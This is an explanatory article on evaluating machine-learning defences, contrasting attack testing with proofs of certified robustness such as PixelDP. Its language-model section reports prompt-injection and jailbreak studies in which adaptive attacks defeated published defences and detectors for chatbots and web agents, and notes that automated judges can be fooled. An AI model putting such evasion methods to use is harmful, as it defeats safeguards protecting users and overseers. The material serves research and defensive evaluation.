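# Certified robustness and differential-privacy guarantees compared with testing machine-learning defences by attack

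## Adversarial examples and two ways of measuring a defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a photograph whose pixels have been altered too faintly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks.

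Engineers have since proposed many defences, and there are two ways to measure how well a defence works. A tester can attack the defended model and count how often it fails. A researcher can instead prove that no change of a stated kind to a given input will make the model fail. The two methods usually give different numbers for the same model. Some of the proofs rest on differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists first used to protect people whose records are in a database.

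### A panda and a gibbon

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration of an adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added a faint pattern that changed every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

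The pattern looks like noise but is calculated from the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. For each number in the image, Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. They then moved every number by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raised it. This procedure, which they named the fast gradient sign method, takes one calculation.

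Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this attack works because tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If the input has n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker moves each input number by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. For an image with 150,000 numbers and an ε of 0.007, the shift is about 1,050 times the average weight, although no single number has changed visibly. Deep networks are not linear sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to succeed. This is one of several hypotheses. Vassilev and colleagues mention another, that models rely on features of an image that do not match what people perceive.

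Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change does far less damage, because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel out. Training on random noise also gives little protection against adversarial examples. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits, and a network trained on randomly disturbed images misclassified 86.2%. A network of the same kind trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. This last technique, called adversarial training, remains one of the main defences. However, the 17.9% error rate was measured under one fast attack, and a slower, more thorough attack could have produced a higher one.

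### What the attacker may do

No model withstands every possible change to its input, since an unrestricted attacker could replace the panda image with a photo of a gibbon. Any claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows.

Researchers treat an image as a list of numbers and use a norm to measure how much an attacker changes it. Suppose an attacker alters two pixel values, one by 3 levels and the other by 4. The L2 norm of the change is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4. All the inputs within a given distance of the original form a norm ball, and a typical threat model lets the attacker pick any point in the ball.

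Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate the size of L2 changes to an image. If 1.0 is the full range from black to white, an L2 change of 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changes of the same L2 size can therefore range from one obvious dot to a faint change across many pixels that few people would notice.

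A limit in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number by up to 8 levels out of 255. Changing them all by the full 8 levels produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the L2 radius within which many defences offer a proof.

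Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. This is a strong assumption, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that testers make it mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs, and grey-box attacks lie in between. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it.

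The threat model must also specify when the attack happens. An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model, as with the panda. A poisoning attack changes the data the model learns from, for example by adding mislabelled images to the training set. Some attacks need both changes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error. A proof of robustness to evasion does not by itself cover poisoning, and the accuracy measures below concern evasion.

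### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a tester has run a particular set of attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that this kind of robustness is specific to a given attack.

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change within a stated set alters the model's prediction. If the set is a norm ball, its size is the certified radius. A certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same, so a model that labels every picture a panda would have a certificate for every picture. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly and the certified radius is at least a stated size. Since the proof covers every point in the ball, it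 holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, stress that certified accuracy will hold however effective future attacks become.

Neither measure is quite the quantity that a user wants, which is true robust accuracy: the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly at every point in the ball. For one model, one test set and one threat model, the order is fixed:

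certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The left-hand inequality holds if the proof method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a vulnerable input. Most practical methods are incomplete, so they may fail to certify some robust inputs, and Cohen and colleagues describe them as conservative for this reason. The right-hand inequality holds because a truly robust input survives every permitted attack, including those the tester ran. A vulnerable input can also survive if the tester missed the change that would have caused an error. According to *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), attack tests can therefore substantially underestimate the true error.

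Suppose a tester has 100 images. The model classifies 90 of them correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacks cause it to misclassify 10 of those 90, leaving 80. The proof method certifies 55 of the 80, so true robust accuracy is between 55% and 80%. For each of the other 25 images, it is unknown whether the attacks missed a weakness or the model is robust and the method could not prove it.

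If an attack succeeds within an image's certified radius, there is an error in the proof, the program or the test, so attacks are a useful check on certificates. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier whose design limits how fast its output can change, computed certificates for it, and then tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. One of their networks had a clean accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10, and its certified accuracy did not exceed its accuracy under attack at any radius, as expected.

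| L2 radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Unknown (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 22.2 |

The unknown share more than triples as the ball grows, but it need not be large. Lai and colleagues also list published results for three networks trained for provable robustness at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Their certified accuracy is 34.6% to 35.3%, and their accuracy under attack is only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points higher, so their true robust accuracy is known for practical purposes. A small gap makes the measurement precise but doesn't mean the defence is good. The robust accuracy of these networks is low, and they misclassify about half of all images even with no attacker present.

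Certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack when the two figures refer to different threat models. A larger network by Lai and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 57.2% at an L2 radius of 72/255, but its accuracy falls to 21.0% under L-infinity attacks of 8/255. These attacks can move an input about six times as far in L2 distance as the certificates cover, so the result does not contradict the certificates. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots L2 certificates alongside L-infinity attacks and attributes the gap at small perturbations to the pessimism of certificates. The plot cannot support that explanation, because the gap could also come from the difference in norms.

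Two smaller qualifications apply even when the threat models match. First, some certificates rely on random sampling and hold with a very high probability that the researcher chooses in advance, so the left-hand inequality carries the same small risk of error. Second, all the figures describe a test set. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives a theorem that certified accuracy on the underlying distribution of inputs is a lower bound on accuracy against any norm-bounded attacker, but researchers can only estimate that certified accuracy from the images they have.

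### Narrowing the gap

Better attacks narrow the gap by lowering the upper bound. A tester can give the search more steps and more starting points, or adapt it to the defence. Each new success proves that the defence fails on an image whose status was unknown. A failed search doesn't prove that the defence holds, and several defences that looked strong at first later failed against better attacks.

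Better proofs narrow the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack by raising certified accuracy. A tighter analysis can give the same model a larger certified radius without retraining. A complete method certifies every image on which the model is in fact robust, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that no such method had scaled beyond networks of moderate size, around 100,000 internal values. Researchers can also train a new model that is easier to prove robust. Its true robust accuracy may be higher or lower than the old model's, so the gap can shrink because accuracy under attack has fallen.

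It is hard to tell how much of the gap between a certified radius and the failures an attack finds comes from cautious proofs and how much from the attack missing closer failures. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) measures this gap input by input, for models that predict quantities instead of classes. On 82 test inputs, an attack search found failures at 3.4 times the certified radius on average, and on 18 others it found none up to its search limit. Because the search can miss failures, the true breaking point may lie anywhere between the certified radius and the first failure found, so the proofs are not necessarily too cautious by a factor of 3.4.

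### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a small change of input can shift the output of a randomized computation. Lecuyer and colleagues give the usual definition. Let A be a randomized algorithm, and let d and d′ be any two databases that differ in one entry. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

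The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the two distributions must be, and the less an observer can learn about the entry that differs. The bound applies in both directions because d and d′ can be swapped.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its 1,000 patients have diabetes. The count is 100 if Anna's entry is "no" and 101 if it is "yes", so anyone who knows the other 999 entries can work out hers from the exact figure. To prevent this, the hospital makes the count less accurate by adding random noise with an average size of 10, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The chance that the published figure exceeds 105 is then 30.3% if her entry is "no" and 33.5% if it is "yes". The ratio of these chances is 1.105, or e^0.1, and no other set of outcomes gives a larger ratio. The release therefore satisfies the definition of differential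 privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. A δ of 0.001 would allow the chances to differ by a further tenth of a percentage point.

The robustness proofs rely on two properties of DP. The first is that further processing cannot weaken the guarantee. The hospital can round the noisy count, plot it or feed it into a neural network, and the result is as private as before, as long as the later steps do not use the raw records.

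The second property is that larger changes weaken the guarantee gradually. When δ = 0, changing k entries replaces ε with k × ε. If ten entries switch from "no" to "yes", the count rises from 100 to 110 and the chance of a published figure above 105 rises from 30.3% to 69.7%, a factor of 2.3. The permitted factor is e^1, or about 2.72. When δ is positive, the additive allowance also grows.

Under the definition, the distance between d and d′ can be an L2 or L-infinity norm instead of a count of entries, and d can be an image, with its pixels as the records. Lecuyer and colleagues developed their defence, PixelDP, by applying the definition this way.

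## The case for testing defences with attacks

Researchers can test systems by attack even when nobody knows how to certify them. A certificate requires a mathematical description of what the attacker may change and a model in a form that a proof method can handle. Anyone who can submit inputs to a system and read its outputs can attack it without meeting these requirements.

An attack can test the whole system that people use, including parts whose design the owner keeps secret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports attacks on Google's proprietary filter Model Armor together with the language model behind it.

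The tester can also choose any threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that the harm an adversary can do depends on the domain and on the adversary. A tester can imitate whichever adversary the system's owner fears. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested some image classifiers against small changes to every pixel, another against large changes to a few pixels, and a speech-recognition system against changes to the sound. The systems, none of which had to be specially designed for testing, included groups of networks that vote, networks that calculate with low-precision numbers, and detectors that reject suspicious inputs.

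Attacking a model does not alter it, so the test does not reduce its accuracy. The test also measures a weakness that accuracy on ordinary inputs does not show. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, small changes to the input can reduce a model that beats humans on ordinary inputs to the level of random guessing, so resistance to such changes is a separate measure of progress in machine learning.

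### Building a sound test

These advantages are small if the attack is weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend that developers begin with a claim specific enough to refute. Their example is 90% accuracy when the attacker has full access to the model and can change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 255. The tester then designs an adaptive attack on the finished defence, and any later change to the defence requires a new one.

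The tester should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues explain that a defence does not become more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for defences that, like modern encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not for those that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

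For image classifiers, the usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, moving the image back inside the norm ball whenever a step leaves it. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's loss rises fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the vulnerable inputs, so PGD fails to find them and the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues named this effect "obfuscated gradients".

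They listed five checks that can expose it. A multi-step search should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who cannot. Random guessing within the ball should not find failures that the search missed. A larger ball should produce more failures, and an attacker with no limit on the change should always succeed.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined illustrates the last check. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.5. Changes of that size can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could get more than about a tenth of a ten-class test set right. The attack had therefore failed to find changes that must exist, though the developers had presented the results as evidence of robustness.

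Passing all five checks does not show that the attack worked. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list cannot be the basis of a conclusive test, because some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the listed signs.

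A tester must also let the search run long enough to finish. One defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% in its original evaluation, which used a ten-step search. Tramèr and colleagues cut this to 10% with a longer search, and to zero with repeated runs and a second type of attack.

Testing with several attacks is better than testing with one, provided that the tester counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. One attack makes it misclassify 30 of them, and a second attack also causes 30 errors, 10 of them on the same images. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but the model classifies only 50 images correctly under both, so its empirical robust accuracy is 50%.

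Standard suites test defences with a fixed set of attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines several attacks that need no manual tuning. RobustBench, a benchmark from the same year, standardizes comparisons of models' robustness. Because every model faces the same attacks, the scores are easier to compare than those from developers' own tests. However, such a suite is not adapted to any particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have beaten all the defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated. A low score on a standard suite is therefore good evidence of weakness, but a defence that scores well still needs to be tested with adaptive attacks.

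### The record for image classifiers

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine defences whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the developers' chosen threat models.

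Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, including ICLR. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and reported on every one. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen, using only well-known techniques.

The table gives selected results from the two studies. The rows are not comparable because the image collections and the permitted changes differ.

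| Study | Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported (%) | After adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Recoding pixel values in coarse steps | 50 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues | The same, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Athalye and colleagues | Transforming the image before classification | over 60 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues | Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |
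| Athalye and colleagues | "Purifying" the image with a generative model | 46 | 9 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Keeping only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Combining networks through an error-correcting code | 57 | under 5 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Training a group of networks to disagree | 48.4 | 0 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | about 50 | 32 |
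| Tramèr and colleagues | Adversarially trained detectors, one per class | 55 | 37 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Blending the input with other images, with adversarial training | about 57 | 43.9 |

Detectors as a group did no better. One detector's developers claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial images, but it caught none of those that Tramèr and colleagues made to evade it. To fool the speech-recognition defence, the attackers needed a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

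### Adversarial training

Every defence in the table that kept at least 30% accuracy includes adversarial training. In the ICLR study, the two defences that kept roughly the accuracy their developers had claimed also used adversarial training. The stronger of the two was Madry and colleagues' 2018 version, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 Athalye and colleagues could not reduce below 47% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

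Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average loss on the training images as small as possible. Madry and colleagues instead minimized the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and δ is any change within the norm ball. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Each round of training attacks the current network, then trains it on the images that fooled it. The early version by Goodfellow and colleagues was similar but used a one-step attack.

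How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. When developers added a component that weakened this attack, the network learned to resist only weak attacks. The recoding defence with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, well below the result for adversarial training alone. Deleting and reconstructing pixels left 32%, although the same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Blending images left 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending. The extra component either added almost nothing or lowered accuracy, and only an adaptive test could show this.

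Adversarial training has limits too. The network of Madry and colleagues is 47% accurate under attack, so it fails on more than half of the test images. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity changes gives limited protection against other kinds of change. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, so although testing by attack doesn't reduce accuracy, using the defence that tested best does.

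### The record for language models and web agents

Large language models, which generate text, face different attacks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce content that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so a higher figure means a weaker defence.

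In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences. The developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the developers had reported a rate of 2%, and Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. PIGuard, a detector, did better than most but still let through 71% of attacks. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

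More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues still see some practical value in detectors because they can stop unsophisticated attacks.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of testing to web agents, programs that use a language model to click, type and download files on a person's behalf. It tested ten defences for agents that see only a screenshot, and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. On average, adaptive attacks made the screenshot-only agents complete a harmful action in 91.87% of runs, and the other agents in 91.99%.

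These averages are weak evidence about the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed against the benchmark's fixed attacks. Averaged across the defences, the fixed attacks succeeded about 78% of the time against the screenshot agents and 81% against the others. Zhang and colleagues also reran the defences on an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious request openly. For agents that receive the list of page elements, the results depended heavily on which benchmark was used.

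| Defence | Older benchmark (%) | New benchmark, fixed attacks (%) | New benchmark, adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 89.3 | – |
| WARD-2B, a detector | 0.0 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 0.0 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 0.0 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

Zhang and colleagues obtained the zeros themselves rather than repeating the developers' claims. WARD-2B failed as soon as the attacks were worded less obviously, before anyone adapted an attack to it. SnapGuard failed mainly against attacks adapted to it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model in DeAction, so its figures may not represent the version its developers built.

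Training WARD-2B on the new attack pages cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero, but it also raised the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 76.7%. A tester who counted only successful attacks would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

### Two readings of the record

One reading of these failures is that testing corrects itself. Researchers found each failure by testing, most of them within a few years of the defence appearing. In the 2020 study, the developers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth group did not reply to the first message. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that developers tested with adaptive attacks also rose, from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Adversarial training withstood attacks by outsiders and became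 the baseline for other defences.

On the other reading, passing a test proves little. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study failed, even though testing practice had improved. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the adversarially trained detectors to withstand attack, because the developers seemed to have done everything right, but accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The improvement also did not carry over to language models, where Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of defences to be worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is for a serious attempt to break it to fail.

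A defence can get a perfect score because the test is faulty. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a simple filter between an agent and the tools it uses, such as email and databases. The filter cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a common benchmark, from 57.7% to zero. They took this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and proposed stronger ones. On another benchmark, the attack success rate with the filter was 16.3%, which they attribute partly to a scoring rule that counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

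The two readings are compatible because they apply at different times. Over several years, outsiders' attacks have separated adversarial training from many defences that do not work. But a person choosing a new defence usually has only its developers' test results, which were a poor guide in these studies. The studies do not give an overall failure rate for defences, because most of the researchers chose which defences to attack. The ICLR study is the closest to a fair sample, because it covered all nine defences that met its criteria at one conference. Seven of them failed.

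Researchers can use certificates to check how much a test misses. For the three L-infinity networks that Lai and colleagues listed, certified accuracy almost equalled accuracy under attack, so the attacks had found nearly every weakness. This is strong evidence that attacks on image classifiers can be thorough, but the networks' training made them easy to analyse, and nobody could have known how thorough the attacks were without the proofs.

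### Why testing is getting harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the move from image classifiers to language models has made attacks harder to evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image is within the limit and the label is wrong, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. People without specialist knowledge struggle to judge whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

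Testers often leave this judgement to another language model, which can introduce errors. Some automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attacker may also fool the judge. If a defence filters text in much the same way as the judge scores it, the defence can get a nearly perfect score while both miss the same harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for reasons like these.

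The attacker also has many more options. A norm ball limits changes to an image, but a jailbreak can be any text, and some attackers can retrain the model. Automated search works poorly on text because words do not change in small continuous steps as pixel values do. Rando and colleagues reported that people still found stronger attacks than computers, and the competition run by Nasr and colleagues later in the year suggested the same. A thorough test therefore needs skilled people, which makes it expensive and difficult to repeat.

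Measuring how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness is also harder. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single test set covers everything people ask a language model to do. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems. Neither can tell whether a better result comes from a better defence or from a patch against last month's attacks.

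## The case for proof: differential privacy applied to a model's input

Lecuyer and his colleagues at Columbia University concluded from the record of broken defences that better testing would not be enough. Attack tests and adversarial training both depend on the attacks known at the time. In slides for a 2019 conference talk, they described the result as an arms race that attackers are winning. They wanted to know the lowest accuracy that any attack of a given size could cause, including attacks not yet invented, and whether any such attack could change a particular prediction.

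Earlier defences with proofs depended on internal details of the network and worked only on small networks and simple images. One group conceded that parts of its defence would be "completely infeasible" on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. PixelDP, built by Lecuyer and colleagues, adds random noise at one point early in the network. The proof requires a limit on how much the computation before that point can amplify a change in the input, but it places almost no conditions on the computation after it.

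### Pixels as database records

In PixelDP, the image is the database and its pixels are the records. The computation, A, gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The noise makes the scores random, so the model chooses the label with the highest average score, where E[A_k(x)] is the average score of label k for image x.

Two runs on nearly identical images can still produce different scores, because each run draws new noise. The averages are stable, however, and Lecuyer and colleagues proved this in a short lemma. Let x′ be any image within the permitted distance of x. Differential privacy limits the probability that a score exceeds any given level t:

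P(A_k(x) > t) ≤ e^ε × P(A_k(x′) > t) + δ

The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities as t runs from 0 to 1. Summing both sides therefore gives the same limit for the average:

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε × E[A_k(x′)] + δ

The limit also holds with x and x′ swapped. An attack can therefore reduce the top label's average score to no less than (E[A_top(x)] − δ) / e^ε, and can raise a rival's to no more than e^ε × E[A_rival(x)] + δ. If the first number is larger than the second for every rival, no permitted attack can change the prediction. Rearranging gives the condition for a certificate:

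E[A_top(x)] > e^(2ε) × E[A_runner-up(x)] + (1 + e^ε) × δ

Suppose that ε is 1, δ is 0.05 and the top score is 0.90. If the runner-up's score is 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.56, so the image gets a certificate. At worst, an attack could lower the top score to 0.31 and raise the runner-up's to 0.19. If the runner-up's score is 0.10, the right-hand side is about 0.92, so the image gets no certificate.

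The second image is in fact robust. The scores add up to 1, so the other labels' scores total 0.10, and the lemma applies to that total as well as to each score. An attack can raise the total to at most 0.32, which leaves the top label with at least 0.68. The condition is therefore sound but more cautious than necessary. Cohen and colleagues soon replaced it with a tighter analysis for Gaussian noise, and Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, later derived the same result from a newer form of differential privacy.

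### The noise layer

The designer divides the network into a first part, g, and a second part, h, and adds the noise between them:

A(x) = h(g(x) + noise)

The amount of noise depends on two numbers. The design bound, L, is the size of attack that the designer wants to withstand. The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that the output of g can change per unit of change in the image. Lecuyer and colleagues used two standard kinds of noise, with these standard deviations:

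- Laplace noise: √2 × Δ × L / ε, which gives δ = 0
- Gaussian noise: √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ × L / ε, which is valid only for ε up to 1

Δ measures the change in g's output as the sum of the sizes of the individual changes when the noise is Laplace, and by the L2 norm when it is Gaussian. Lecuyer and colleagues chose Gaussian noise for their defences against L2 attacks.

The noise is much larger than the attack. With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 1, the Gaussian standard deviation is 2.54 × L. For L = 0.1, noise added directly to the pixels would have a standard deviation of 65 levels out of 255. Over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it would typically move the image an L2 distance of about 14, or 140 times the size of the attack. A classifier can tolerate this much noise because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, and because it trains on noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues found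 that without noise in training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

If the noise stays the same, doubling the attack size doubles ε. (The paper's text has "halve", but the formula beside it shows a doubling.) For each image, PixelDP can therefore search for the largest attack size at which the condition still holds and report it as the certified radius.

The designer must also choose where to add the noise. If the noise is added to the image, the sensitivity is 1. After the first layer, the sensitivity is still easy to calculate, because that layer usually computes only weighted sums. Further into the network, the designer has to multiply the limits for successive layers, and the result quickly becomes too loose to be useful. The layers after the noise cannot weaken the differential-privacy guarantee, provided no connection bypasses the noise and carries earlier information to a later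 layer.

Ordinary training would undo the protection by enlarging the weights in g. Larger weights make the signal stronger relative to the noise, which reduces the training loss, but they also increase the sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore constrained these weights throughout training to keep the sensitivity at or below 1.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this control matters. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them through attention, a mechanism with no general limit on its sensitivity. When Yan and colleagues added the noise after the first attention block, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was as high at every noise level as it was without noise. The network had learned to overcome the noise, and without a limit on sensitivity,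 its robustness could not be certified.

Yan and colleagues then moved the noise to just after the patch embedding, the linear step that comes before attention. Gaussian noise reduced accuracy gradually, as the theory predicts, but with Laplace noise the network did no better than guessing. PixelDP's sensitivity bound for Laplace noise was such an overestimate that enforcing it shrank the signal to about 4% of the noise. A different constraint on the weights solved this problem, and Yan and colleagues adapted a known privacy result to certify the repaired networks. PixelDP can therefore work with newer kinds of network, but the designer still has to find a suitable place to add the noise and a reasonably tight sensitivity bound.

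### An autoencoder in front of Inception

To avoid training a large ImageNet classifier from scratch, Lecuyer and colleagues used Inception-v3, a network with 23 million parameters that Google had already trained and released. They placed a small autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) in front of Inception. The autoencoder added noise after its first layer, so Inception received only a differentially private copy of the image.

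Lecuyer and colleagues trained the autoencoder separately, then trained Inception for 20,000 more steps to adapt it to the noisy copies, without changing its structure. The autoencoder is much smaller than Inception, so it is much faster to train. According to the paper, this was the first defence to certify accuracy against L2 attacks for a network and a set of images this large.

### Estimating the averages

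No formula gives the exact average score of a large network, so PixelDP estimates it by running the network many times, with new noise each time, and taking the mean. It then calculates a margin of error and applies the condition to the lowest plausible top score and the highest plausible runner-up score.

This makes certificates harder to obtain. The first image above has scores of 0.90 and 0.05. If there are ten labels and the required confidence is 95%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a margin of 0.055 with 1,000 runs. The top score could then be as low as 0.845 and the runner-up's as high as 0.105, which raises the threshold to 0.96, so the image gets no certificate at the full design bound. With 10,000 runs, the margin is 0.017 and the threshold is 0.68, so the image is certified. Lecuyer and colleagues also used a second inequality, which gives a smaller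 margin when the scores vary little from run to run, and found that 300 runs were typically enough to certify a prediction.

The only uncertainty in a certificate comes from the margin of error in estimating the average scores. If the averages could be calculated exactly, the certificate would be certain. A score is never greater than 1, so an event with probability δ can change an average score by at most δ, and the condition already allows for this change in the term (1 + e^ε) × δ. A δ of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that one certificate in twenty is wrong, although people working on privacy often think of δ as the probability that the guarantee fails.

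Because PixelDP estimates averages, it has a small chance of certifying a prediction that an attack could change. More runs can make this chance as small as the designer wants. An attacker can increase it only by submitting the same input many times or by controlling the random numbers.

Releasing noisy results repeatedly weakens privacy. If a hospital published 300 noisy counts of the same patients, a reader could average them and remove most of the noise. PixelDP averages a model's outputs over repeated noisy runs in the same way, but this does not weaken the robustness guarantee, because the lemma is about the average output.

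### Two uses of a certificate

A system can act on certified predictions and leave the rest to a person. In their slides, Lecuyer and colleagues give the example of a venue that identifies ticket holders by their faces. If the prediction is certified, the visitor goes in. Otherwise, someone checks the ticket.

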